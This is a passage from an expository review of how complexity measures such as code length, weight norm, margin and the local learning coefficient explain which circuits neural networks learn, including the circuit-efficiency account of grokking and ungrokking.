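A researcher can compute a prequential code length without knowing anything about circuits, but must train networks to do it. Ranking two solutions also requires data that isolate each one. Marty and colleagues create such data by shuffling every feature of the images except one, so that the network can learn only from that feature. In modular addition, the training pairs can't isolate either solution, because the lookup table and the rotations produce the same labels on them. Replacing the answers with random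 ones would force memorization, but it would change the task as well as the circuit.

The result also depends on when each round of training stops. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained memorized their training pairs long before they predicted new ones well. Encoding the next label would take many more bits if training stopped after memorization than if it continued until the networks generalized. A researcher fixing this measure in advance must therefore also fix the stopping rule.

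### Weight norm and margin

Weight size is a natural complexity measure when training uses weight decay, but comparing solutions by it requires holding something else fixed, such as how confidently they answer. The margin measures this confidence. On one example, it is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The margin of a whole dataset is the smallest margin on any of its examples.

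Larger weights can increase the margin without improving the solution. In a network whose neurons square their inputs, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by eight, because the doubled input weights contribute a factor of four and the doubled output weights a factor of two. Researchers therefore rescale the weights to a norm of 1 before measuring the margin. The solution with the largest normalized margin is also the one that needs the smallest weights to reach a given margin.

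Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, used this measure to explain why networks add with waves. They rely on an earlier theorem that, as the weight penalty in training shrinks towards zero, the normalized margin of the solution that minimizes loss plus penalty approaches the largest possible value. So they could use mathematics alone to look for the solution with the largest margin, then compare it with what networks learn.

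Their network adds modulo a prime p and has one hidden layer. For inputs a and b, each neuron adds the score

(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to each candidate answer c, where u, v and w are lists of weights. The proof that the best network uses waves has two main steps.

Morwani and colleagues first consider a single neuron and use a Fourier transform to split u, v and w into frequencies. The neuron's average contribution to the correct answer, compared with the wrong ones, is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. With a limited norm, this sum is largest when the neuron uses only one frequency. If the neuron splits its squared weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of about 2.83, so the two products add up to 71% of what a single frequency would give.

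The second step combines neurons. A network with one frequency has a good average, but the margin depends on the closest wrong answer, and the neighbours of the correct answer score almost as well as it does. Using all the frequencies equally fixes this. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, and their cosines sum to 56 at the correct answer and exactly −0.5 at every wrong one. Since all the wrong answers tie, the worst case equals the average, which is already as high as it can be.

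By the theorem, therefore, every maximum-margin network with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, consists of single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency. Morwani and colleagues also construct a solution that fits all the data without concentrating on particular frequencies, and it has a smaller margin. They thus show both that a rival solution exists and that the measure ranks it lower, which few simplicity explanations do.

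This prediction came after the circuit was known, since the paper set out to explain the findings of Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues. But the measure comes from the training objective, which leaves little room for adjustment. The main choice is the norm, which adds up the cubes of each neuron's weight size, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. The paper uses cubes because the proof needs them to combine neurons, a reason with no obvious connection to favoring waves. In networks trained with this penalty, almost all of each neuron's power was in one frequency. With ReLUs and the ordinary penalty, the typical share was about 90%, so the prediction held approximately outside the conditions of the proof.

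The theorem is less successful on other details. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues made significant use of 5 frequencies, not 56. These transformers do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so the mismatch does not refute it, but it also cannot fully explain what they learned. The theorem also assumes that the network trains on every pair of numbers. This leaves no unseen pairs, so the theorem cannot explain whether a network memorizes or generalizes.

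Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for groups such as S5. Each neuron should stay within one irreducible representation, and the network should use every nontrivial one. Their networks trained on S5 behaved much as predicted. However, the result requires 1,190 neurons. The S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues had 128 and typically learned just two representations. Because the result covers networks with room for every representation, it doesn't predict which ones a narrower network will learn. To predict that, someone would have to solve the margin problem again for narrower networks.

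*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies waves in modular addition by following training step by step. It derives the order in which a network learns frequencies, rather than which finished solution is best. A proof about the best solution does not yet explain how training finds it, and the paper states that a precise explanation of these features "remains open."

Outside such solvable cases, a researcher can choose weight norm as the measure in advance but can't calculate it for a particular circuit without that circuit's weights. The same is true of a related measure used in one explanation of grokking, the size of a circuit's output scores (its logits) per unit of weight norm.

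### The local learning coefficient

Dinh and colleagues criticized flatness measures that change when someone rescales the weights without changing the function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

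Take a trained solution and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of its own. Call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to pin down the weights when the permitted error is halved, and a lower value means a simpler solution.

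Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each depend on two weights. For x² + y², λ = 1, and halving the tolerance halves the area. For x²y⁴, λ = 1/4, and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area, because the weights can change in more directions without raising the loss much. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much lower.

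Lau and colleagues prove that smoothly relabelling the weights leaves λ unchanged. In the sharpness example, the network with weights 1 and 1 and the rescaled one with weights 10 and 0.1 differ a hundredfold, but both have λ = 1/2. Each solution lies on a curve of equally good settings, and the loss rises only when the weights move off that curve.

The theory also implies a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. It concerns an idealized Bayesian learner, which gives each weight setting a probability based on how well it explains the data. With n examples, this learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

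n × loss + λ log n.

Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss 0.01 lower. The learner favours the first until it has about 43,000 examples, and the second after that. Someone who had measured both coefficients could predict this switch.

But researchers can measure λ only for a solution they already have. The method of Lau and colleagues starts from trained weights, takes many small random steps around them and records how much the loss rises on average. It also needs the data, since λ depends on them. So it can't rank circuits that nobody has found yet. A researcher could build two circuits by hand and compare them before training anything, but the result would apply only to those versions, since a trained network might implement the same algorithm with a different λ.

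Lau and colleagues tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true coefficients are known, and on image and language models. In one image network, higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower coefficients and better accuracy. None of the experiments compared two circuits for the same task.

### Which measure does training minimize?

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that networks generalize because far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones. Skalse co-authored *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, which supports this view, but points out that the results do not identify which complexity measure networks minimize and "merely show that this result holds for many different complexity measures". Skalse guesses that fully connected networks minimize something close to Boolean circuit complexity,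 the number of basic logical operations needed to compute a function. Confirming this would make it easier to predict what a network will learn.

Valle Pérez and colleagues see the same fact as a strength, since the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary measure. That is a fair reply if the claim is that networks prefer simple functions in general. It doesn't help when a circuit is simpler than its rival on one measure and more complex on another, which is when a researcher could choose the measure to suit the result. Correlations across functions ranging from constant to random are also a poor guide to how two fairly simple functions will rank.

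Another answer is that the measure should come from the learner. In the comments on Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the local learning coefficient paper, says that Kolmogorov complexity concerns the function itself, while the coefficient concerns how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution within a particular network's weights. Murfet grants that someone could build a learner for which the intuitively simpler function has the higher coefficient. Skalse had used such an example, with polynomials, to show that a low coefficient does not guarantee a simple function. Both expect the two measures to be related, and Murfet agrees that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well.

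Another commenter goes further and says that the complexity of a function is "not a very meaningful concept" for a network's learning, and that any bias should be understood in terms of the weights. The commenter also objects to treating training as random sampling, because this can't explain why networks that can generalize on modular addition sometimes memorize instead. This objection seems right, since a measure like P(f), which is based only on random weight settings, leaves out the path that training takes.

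### Arbitrary or circular

These exchanges leave anyone who wants to explain a circuit by its simplicity with a dilemma. If the complexity measure is independent of the learner, like program length in Python, there seems to be no reason for training to favor circuits that are simple by that measure. But a measure that comes from the learner may make the explanation circular. For example, prequential code length is calculated from the speed of learning, so claiming that a network learned A before B because A has a shorter prequential code adds little to the observation that it learned A faster.

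P(f) can be circular in the same way. If we define the complexity of a function as −log₂ P(f), so that a function produced by one weight setting in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, random sampling favours simple functions by definition. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* raises this objection against explanations based on volume, but defends simplicity bias as "a well-defined property of the learning setup", since the architecture and the starting weights determine how probable each function is. It is still a tautology to say that random sampling finds common functions. The claim that gradient descent finds them too is factual, and the paper's own results show that gradient descent can depart considerably from this pattern.

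The circle breaks when researchers measure complexity in one setting and test it in another. "She won because she is faster" is empty if "faster" means only that she finished first in that race. It is a real explanation if it refers to times from earlier races that she ran alone, because a runner with better times can still lose. Simplicity measures can work the same way:

- The Occam's razor paper measured bias in untrained networks and predicted what trained ones would learn.
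- Marty and colleagues measured code lengths for features in isolation and used them to predict the amount of data at which networks would switch between competing features. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

In both cases, what counted as simple depended on the learner, but the prediction could still have been wrong. Training might have overridden the bias in the random networks, and features might have interfered with each other when they appeared together.

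Such a success is stronger evidence when the two settings differ more. Using learning speed measured with one seed to predict the result for another is only slightly risky. Predicting the result for a different amount of data is riskier, and predicting it for a different architecture would be riskier still, though a failure there might only mean that the new architecture has a different bias. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can contain arbitrary prior knowledge about a task, which lowers the code length. For example, the scrambled addition table would have a short code length for a network pretrained on it. So a researcher has to specify the learner as precisely as the measure.

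An arbitrary complexity measure is still testable if researchers fix it in advance, so arbitrariness is a less serious problem than it looks. Researchers used Lempel-Ziv complexity in 2018 and again in the later Occam's razor work without adjusting it to each target function. Its successes therefore count as evidence, even though no optimizer compresses strings. But these successes don't show whether Lempel-Ziv complexity itself matters or only correlates with something that does.

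In the table, "the learner" includes the architecture and the way its weights represent a function.

| Measure | Available before the circuit is found? | Independent of the learner? | Tested on circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity and similar stand-ins | Yes, given the function's outputs | Yes | No, only on functions |
| Share of random weight settings, P(f) | Yes, but direct counting works only for common functions | No | No, only on functions |
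| Prequential code length | Yes, after training on data that isolate each solution | No | On competing features, but not on identified circuits |
| Weight norm | The formula is, but its value usually requires each circuit's weights | No | Yes, with mixed results: it favours rotations in modular addition but ranks standard and standard_sign wrongly in S5 |
| Normalized margin | Yes, where someone can solve for the maximum | No | Yes, on modular addition and groups, mostly in networks close to the theorem's assumptions |
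| Local learning coefficient | No, unless someone builds the solutions by hand | No | Not in the experiments of Lau and colleagues |

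## Did the efficiency explanation of grokking predict anything new?

Weight norm would be a more convincing measure if it had predicted a new effect, instead of only fitting a circuit that researchers already knew. Researchers have made such predictions about grokking, a sudden rise in a network's accuracy on unseen data long after it has fitted the training data. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked when they switched from memorized answers to rotations. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that networks make this switch because the generalizing solution is simpler, and they replace "simpler" with a measurable quantity.

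### More output from the same weights

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits (the scores the network gives candidate answers) with a small weight norm.

Once a network gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by the same number above 1 makes it more confident, which always lowers the usual training loss (cross-entropy). But larger logits normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. If a network contains two circuits that both get the training examples right, it can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit, which produces the same logits with smaller weights, and weakening the other.

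This explains why the network ends up with the efficient circuit, but not why it takes so long. For a delay, the efficient circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training data. Training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. When the correct table needed half the norm of the other and its contribution grew more slowly at first, the simulation grokked. When it needed twice the norm, it never replaced the other table. When both contributions grew at the same speed, performance on unseen data improved immediately.

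### The critical dataset size

Nanda and colleagues suggested that memorizing becomes more complex as the training set grows, while the general solution does not. Varma and colleagues later applied the same idea to efficiency.

Suppose that, for logits of a given size, memorizing one example adds 0.5 to the sum of squared weights, and the rotations need a sum of 500 however many examples there are. With D examples, the two are equally efficient when

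0.5 × D = 500,

so the critical dataset size is 1,000. With 400 examples, memorizing needs only 200 and wins. With 3,830, the number in the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, it needs 1,915 and loses. These numbers are invented, and the real relationship need not be a straight line. The argument requires only that the memorizing circuit's requirement eventually overtakes the other.

The strength of weight decay, β, multiplies both sides of the equation, so it cancels. Stronger weight decay may make the network switch sooner, but it shouldn't change the critical size.

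Near the critical size, the network could keep both circuits or only one. In the simplified model of Varma and colleagues, making a circuit w times as strong multiplies its norm by w^(1/κ), where κ depends on the network's depth. If κ is below 2, both circuits survive, each with a strength proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2−κ)),

where P is the norm it needs for logits of a standard size. At κ = 1.2, the value in their simulation, the exponent is −3, so a circuit that needs half the norm ends up eight times as strong. If κ is 2 or more, the less efficient circuit disappears.

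### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" first predicted that memorizing would become less efficient as the dataset grew, while the rotations' efficiency would stay the same. To study memorizing alone, the researchers trained networks on random answers. To study rotations alone, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that the rotations accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. Both trends appeared. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds, and at the extremes a memorizing network could be more efficient than a rotating one.

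The next two predictions concern what Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". If a network has grokked and then continues training on a small enough part of the same data, memorizing becomes more efficient, so the network should go back to memorizing. They predicted that the change would be sharp near the critical size and that the final accuracy would not depend on the strength of weight decay.

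They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks answered every pair correctly, then continued training them on subsets. On the smallest subsets, the networks lost nearly all their accuracy on the removed pairs, although they had received no new examples, and still answered the remaining pairs correctly. Subsets of around 800 to 1,000 pairs left some networks about 70% accurate on the removed pairs. The accuracy curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. This forgetting, called ungrokking, also occurred in other arithmetic and group tasks, and in most of them the subset size at which it began did not depend on weight decay.

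The fourth prediction was "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to partial accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 networks clearly ended in this state, and others reached it only temporarily. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million passes through the data and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalized fully with more training.

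### Which predictions could have failed?

The efficiency prediction was the closest to what Nanda and colleagues had already suggested. It could still have failed, and it is the only one of the four that tests weight norm directly. However, the test put memorizing at a slight disadvantage because it used random answers. When the task is addition, a + b and b + a have the same answer, so one memorized entry can serve both, which isn't possible with random answers.

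Ungrokking was a riskier prediction. Networks were known to forget old tasks when they trained on new ones, but here the researchers only removed training examples. The network already fit all the remaining examples, so one might have expected it not to change.

The efficiency theory also predicts that more weight decay does not protect the rotations, because the weight decay coefficient β cancels. This prediction was even riskier, since Nanda and colleagues had found that networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, which made the opposite a natural guess.

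Semi-grokking looks like the most striking prediction, but it was the least risky because the theory allowed either outcome. Varma and colleagues say that it is "not strictly implied by our theory". If each of the 200 networks had ended with only one of the two circuits, the theory would not have been refuted. Their simplified model even favours that result. It bases κ on how outputs grow with weights in a plain ReLU network, where two layers give κ = 2, and at that value the less efficient circuit disappears.

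Grokking is weak evidence for the theory, because Varma and colleagues built the theory to explain it. Ungrokking is much better evidence, because the theory also correctly predicts it, whereas a rationalization explains only the result that motivated it. Varma and colleagues published no time-stamped record of the prediction, but a reader can check that it follows from the theory without adjustment.

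That success doesn't favor weight norm over other measures, though. Any measure implies a critical dataset size if it grows with the dataset for memorizing and stays constant for rotations, as a count of stored facts does. A stricter test would calculate the critical size from the measured efficiencies and compare it with the size at which ungrokking begins, but the variation between seeds would make this difficult.

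The critical size also depends on the network's history. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach roughly 70% accuracy, but networks that had already grokked needed less than half as many. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

### Grokking while the weights grow

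Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since networks can grok without it. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, for example, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23 on 90% of the pairs, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm increased.

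A growing norm doesn't by itself contradict the efficiency account, because efficiency is the size of the logits per unit of norm. With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, the logits can keep growing, so the norm may increase even as the network moves to a more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have a built-in bias toward more efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

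This reply doesn't work as well for Kumar and colleagues' network, which they trained with squared error. Squared error rewards outputs for matching fixed targets, not for being as large as possible, so once the outputs are close to their targets, a larger norm for the same outputs means lower efficiency. One possible defence is that the total norm includes leftover starting weights that belong to neither circuit and that weight decay would have removed. Testing this would require measuring the circuits separately.

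*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan et al., 2026) tested the role of the weight norm by rescaling the weights after every step to hold it constant. The networks grokked at every norm tried in this experiment, but the typical wait rose from about 1,500 steps at a norm of 46 to 28,000 at a norm of 71. Without rescaling, the networks grokked when the norm had fallen to about 55. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) had found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, and interpreted this as a threshold. However, the networks held at 71 grokked without their norm falling to 55.

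So the norm doesn't have to fall to a particular value, or fall at all. This fits the efficiency account, since a network with a fixed norm can still lower its loss by finding weights that produce larger logits. But the account did not predict how steeply the wait would increase. The relationship also weakened in transformers with layer normalization, which rescales activations inside the network and so makes the size of the outputs depend less on the size of the weights.

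In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) claim to refute explanations based on weight decay. They trained a teacher network to add modulo 113, then trained a student to add modulo 107 while also copying the teacher's output probabilities. Trained on only 20% of the input pairs, the student generalized without weight decay, even as its weight norm grew. Without a teacher, networks trained on the same fraction failed to generalize within 30,000 steps.

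This evidence is weaker than it looks. A student that copies a teacher's probabilities gets more information than the labels contain, so training it doesn't compare the same two solutions under the same conditions. In the comparison without a teacher, networks trained on 30% of the pairs grokked within 15,000 steps with weight decay but not without it. 30,000 steps is also a short trial. Varma and colleagues trained one network on 1,532 pairs, only 12% of the data, and it generalized fully after about 18 million passes.

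Weight decay can also be too strong. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained very small networks to add modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% of seeds grokked. At a strength of 0.1, 90% did, and at 1.0 none did. The strength of weight decay may cancel out when two working circuits compete, but not when it prevents the network from learning either circuit.

### Other penalties

Networks can also grok under penalties other than the sum of squared weights. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks to add modulo 97 and produced grokking by penalizing either the sum of the absolute weights or the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices built from few independent patterns. With the penalty on absolute weights, the Euclidean norm of the weights grew as the networks generalized.

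They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the wait is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty. Halving the penalty's strength should therefore double the wait, provided it favours a solution that generalizes.

Replacing the ordinary norm with the sum of absolute weights is not post-hoc here if training penalized that sum, because the measure then comes from the training objective. Varma and colleagues had already proved their result about competing circuits for a family of penalties that includes both.

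Measuring circuit weights could also show that the revised measure is wrong. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers never switched to rotations under a penalty on absolute weights, while Notsawo and colleagues' networks did generalize under one. If efficiency explains the difference, the generalizing circuit should need a smaller sum of absolute weights than the memorizing circuit in Notsawo and colleagues' networks, but not in Nanda and colleagues' transformers.

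### Why the network waits

Varma and colleagues leave open why generalizing circuits develop slowly. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network first keeps its internal features almost fixed and fits the training data by combining them, much as a linear model would. It changes the features only later, and then it generalizes. Multiplying the network's outputs by a larger constant prolongs the first stage. Adjusting this constant was enough to eliminate the delay before generalization in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

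The constant scales the logits of both circuits equally, so it doesn't change which one is more efficient. This suggests that the two accounts can both be right, with efficiency helping to determine which circuit the network ends up with and the speed of feature learning determining how long it takes.

The network may also contain much of the general solution before it generalizes. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks to add modulo 97 with 30% of the training answers corrupted, and their accuracy on unseen pairs was only 0.4%. Swaroop then measured the frequency and timing of the wave in each neuron's weights and replaced the weights with perfect waves, which raised accuracy to 95.8%. The memorizing and generalizing circuits may therefore share neurons from early on, which would make it hard to divide the weight norm between them.

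In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues nearly removed the delay by changing the activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input. They replaced ReLUs with a function learned in an outer training loop to improve accuracy on held-out examples. For modular addition, the learned function was wave-shaped. Networks with this function learned to add modulo 27 about ten times as fast as ReLU networks.

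Teney and colleagues attribute grokking to a mismatch between the task and the simplicity bias of ReLU networks. They measure complexity by total variation, which adds up how much a network's output rises and falls along a line between two inputs. Modular addition rises and falls repeatedly, so it seems complex by this measure. They therefore argue that a preference for simplicity delays the general solution, while Varma and colleagues argue that such a preference eventually selects it. The two claims are compatible because they use different measures of simplicity, but someone who says only that "simplicity explains grokking" could cite one or the other to fit any result.

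The faster networks fit the simulation in which both circuits learn at the same speed and no delay appears. But some of them later lost accuracy on unseen data, and Teney and colleagues don't know why. A defender of the efficiency account could say that the new activation function made memorizing more efficient but slower to learn, but that is a guess made to fit the result until someone measures the efficiencies.

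### Would compression be a better measure?

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) argue that having a low weight norm is only one way for a network to be simple, and they instead measure how far its weights can be compressed. They round the weights, simplify the weight matrices, and compress the result with an ordinary file-compression program. They search for the smallest file they can get while changing the network's loss by less than a fixed amount.

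In regularized networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the networks generalized. Without regularization, it stayed high and the networks never generalized.

The result depends on the compression method. Compressing the raw weights gave an almost flat line, and rounding alone didn't reveal the rise and fall in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay. DeMoss and colleagues have a good reason for the extra steps, since raw weights contain a lot of random detail from the start of training. The pattern also held when they changed how much the loss could vary. Still, the method has many parts, and a researcher could adjust them until the expected curve appeared.

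These experiments also don't show that compression explains grokking in cases where weight norm doesn't. Showing that would require compressing networks that grok as their norm grows, like those of Kumar and colleagues. DeMoss and colleagues' unregularized networks didn't grok, and their own regularization method included weight decay.

When simplification occurs depends on how it is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that the rank of the weights, roughly the number of independent patterns in them, fell about 20,000 steps after grokking. It contrasts this with another group's measure of how well the waves in a network are synchronized, which reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. A researcher could use results like these to present simplification as either a cause or a consequence of grokking.

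Replacing weight norm with compression because of the counterexamples would therefore also be post hoc if the only support came from runs that people had already seen. Ungrokking offers a new test. If a small table is simpler than the rotations, a network's compressed size should fall as it returns to memorizing, even though its accuracy on unseen data collapses. Someone relying on the usual association between compression and generalization would expect the opposite.

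For now, the efficiency account works best in the conditions it was designed for: cross-entropy loss, moderate weight decay and two circuits that both fit the training data. There, it explains why dataset size affects which circuit the network ends up using and why weight decay strength often doesn't. It doesn't explain how long the network takes to switch circuits, or why a network trained with squared error and no weight decay would switch at all.

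## Can the winner be predicted when two solutions of known complexity compete?

Ungrokking was a good test of the efficiency account because Varma and colleagues changed the conditions and derived in advance which solution should win. But they were limited to the two solutions available for modular addition, and they had to train networks and measure the weights to compare those solutions. Researchers can also build a task around solutions whose complexity they already know.

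Such a task has to meet four requirements:

1. At least two solutions fit the training data equally well, or the researchers know how much worse one of them fits.
2. The design of the task determines which solution is simpler, so nobody can change the ranking after training.
3. The solutions give different answers on some test inputs.
4. The network can learn each solution when the others aren't available.

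*What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) illustrates the idea with a quiz question: if f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? Always answering 6, adding 3 and doubling all fit the one example, but they give 6, 7 and 8 for f(4). As a test of simplicity, the question fails the second requirement because it doesn't determine whether adding 3 is simpler than doubling.

The fourth requirement is easy to overlook. For example, the S5 networks may have failed to learn the 6-dimensional representation only because they had too few neurons for it.

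### Two early designs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues built inputs from separate numbers, several of which could each predict the label alone. The simplest number is positive for one label and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. The values of a "slab" number fall into bands that alternate between the two labels, so five bands need four cuts and seven need six. The paper measures complexity by the number of cuts, which can be counted before training.

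The networks relied on the one-cut number alone, even when the input also contained 249 slab numbers. Given one five-band number and many seven-band numbers, they relied on the five-band one, so the ranking also correctly predicted the winner among the more complicated features. Shah and colleagues checked the fourth requirement by removing the simplest feature and retraining the networks, which then reached 100% accuracy using the slabs.

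The researchers also made the one-cut number unreliable, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while every seven-band number still predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the one-cut number and got about 5% of new examples wrong. The ranking had again correctly predicted the winner. But it could not have predicted how unreliable the one-cut number must become before networks stop using it, because there is no rule for how many errors an additional cut is worth.

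Another measure may explain the same results. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes work in which Hermann and Lampinen gave networks two image features that predicted the label equally well. The networks usually favoured the feature that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. A number that needs only one cut is probably also easy to read. Researchers can determine both the number of cuts and the ease of reading in advance, so a task in which the two measures predict different winners would help to show which one explains the results.

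Kharitonov and Chaabouni designed tasks around rules instead of features. In one task, they trained each network on a single example, a string of *a*s that becomes an equally long string of *b*s, then tested it on strings up to ten letters shorter or longer. A network that had memorized the example would always produce the same number of *b*s, while one that had learned to count would match the new length.

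Researchers trained each type of network with 100 seeds. Every LSTM without attention (an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time) learned to count perfectly when the training string had 40 letters, but none did when it had 10. At every length, over 90% of transformers memorized. So no single ranking of counting and memorization holds for all these networks, and even for one type of network the ranking depends on the training example.

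To measure this ranking, Kharitonov and Chaabouni used prequential code length. They coded the training example, then the test answers that each rule would give. The rule with the shorter code counted as simpler for that network. For the LSTM without attention, counting had a far shorter code when the training example was 40 letters long, and memorizing had a shorter code when it was 10. The measure also showed a preference when no seed followed either rule perfectly.

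Kharitonov and Chaabouni wanted to measure a bias, and code length is a sensitive way to do that. It is a weak way to predict one, because the code length and the behaviour both depend on how well the same network, trained on the same example, predicts the same test answers. They point out that if they code all the test answers in one block, the code length equals the trained network's prediction error on them. A real prediction needs a complexity score that is calculated independently of the network's predictions on those answers.

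### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues obtained their scores from separate training runs and also supplied the missing exchange rate between complexity and error. Their networks look at a handwritten digit and decide whether it is 5 or higher. Each image can contain three clues:

- **Shape.** The digit's shape gives the right answer, except that the researchers can flip a chosen share of the labels to make it less reliable.
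- **Colour.** Images come from two "environments". In one, digits labelled low are green and digits labelled high are red. In the other, the colours are reversed. If 75% of the images come from the first environment, colour alone is right 75% of the time. With an even split, it is useless alone.
- **Watermark.** A column of 32 pixels at the edge of the image carries a random pattern from one of two banks, one for each environment. The pattern reveals the environment and therefore how to interpret the colour. Together, colour and watermark always give the right label, but a network has to memorize the patterns to use them.

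These clues allow two competitions. In the first, there is no watermark, and colour, which is simple but only 75% reliable, competes with shape, which is perfectly reliable. In the second, the researchers flip 15% of the labels, so shape is 85% reliable. It competes with the combination of colour and watermark, which is perfectly reliable but requires the network to memorize 100 patterns. The researchers can make this combination more complex by enlarging the banks.

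For each candidate solution, Marty and colleagues calculate

total cost = L + N × excess loss,

where L is the solution's description length in bits and N is the number of training examples. The excess loss is the average number of extra bits needed to code a label because the solution predicts it less well than the best possible predictor. They predict that a network trained on N examples will use the solution with the lowest total.

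An example with invented numbers shows how the prediction works. Suppose colour has a description length of 20 bits. Because it is right 75% of the time, it leaves a loss of 0.81 bits per label. Shape has a description length of 400 bits and leaves a loss of only 0.05. The totals are equal when

20 + 0.81 × N = 400 + 0.05 × N,

which gives N = 380/0.76 = 500.

| Training examples | Total for colour (bits) | Total for shape (bits) |
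|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 405 |
| 500 | 425 | 425 |
| 1,000 | 830 | 450 |

The formula also predicts how the switching point moves. If colour is right 90% of the time, its loss falls to 0.47 bits and the switch comes at about 900 examples. If colour stays at 75% but shape needs 780 bits instead of 400, the switch comes at 1,000.

To find the real values of L, the researchers trained new networks on each clue alone, computed the prequential code length, and subtracted the final loss. They also scored partly trained versions of each solution, which have shorter descriptions but predict less well. Including these can make the predicted switch earlier, because a network may do better with a rough version of the shape solution than with colour.

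They then trained other networks on the complete task and determined which clue each one used by shuffling the clues in the test images. Shuffling a clue lowers accuracy if the network relies on it. They defined the observed switching point as the dataset size at which shuffling the second clue began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the first.

The switching points moved as the formula implies. Networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was less reliable, and they switched from shape to the watermark sooner when shape was less reliable. Larger watermark banks delayed the switch to the watermark. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this last effect, but the formula clearly implies a delay, since a larger L for the watermark means that more examples are needed to justify using it.) Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of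 0.976.

### How strong the match is

A correlation shows whether two quantities rise together, not whether they are equal. If every network had switched at twice the predicted size, the correlation would still be 1. The points in Marty and colleagues' plots lie close to the line where prediction equals observation, which largely rules out this problem. But the correlation of 0.976 combines both competitions. If one kind of switch generally needs much more data than the other, the combined correlation could be high even if the predictions within each competition were mediocre.

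The networks also switched gradually. The formula predicts a jump because each candidate uses a separate set of clues, but near the switching point the networks relied on a mixture. The observed switching point therefore depends partly on how it is defined, and it would have come later if defined as the size at which shuffling colour no longer did any damage.

The description lengths are measured on the same type of network that is later tested, so "shape is complex" roughly means that this type of network needs many examples to learn shape. A simpler rule could use the same learning curves without description length. Under that rule, a network switches from colour to shape at the number of examples where training with only shape starts to give better predictions than training with only colour. The description-length rule predicts a later switch because it adds up the losses over the whole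 learning curve, and shape's total is still higher when shape first starts to predict better. Comparing both rules on the same networks would show whether the totals matter or whether a network uses whichever clue it has learned better.

Marty and colleagues did not fit the formula to the observed switches, so they did not adjust the result in the most obvious way, but they do not mention recording their predictions before they trained the test networks. They also had to choose a stopping rule, the dataset sizes and the definition of a switch, and readers cannot tell whether they made these choices before seeing results. The test covers only small networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

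### Remembering urns or counting balls

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies a competition between two in-context learning strategies that use the same input. In-context learning is when a trained model works out a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

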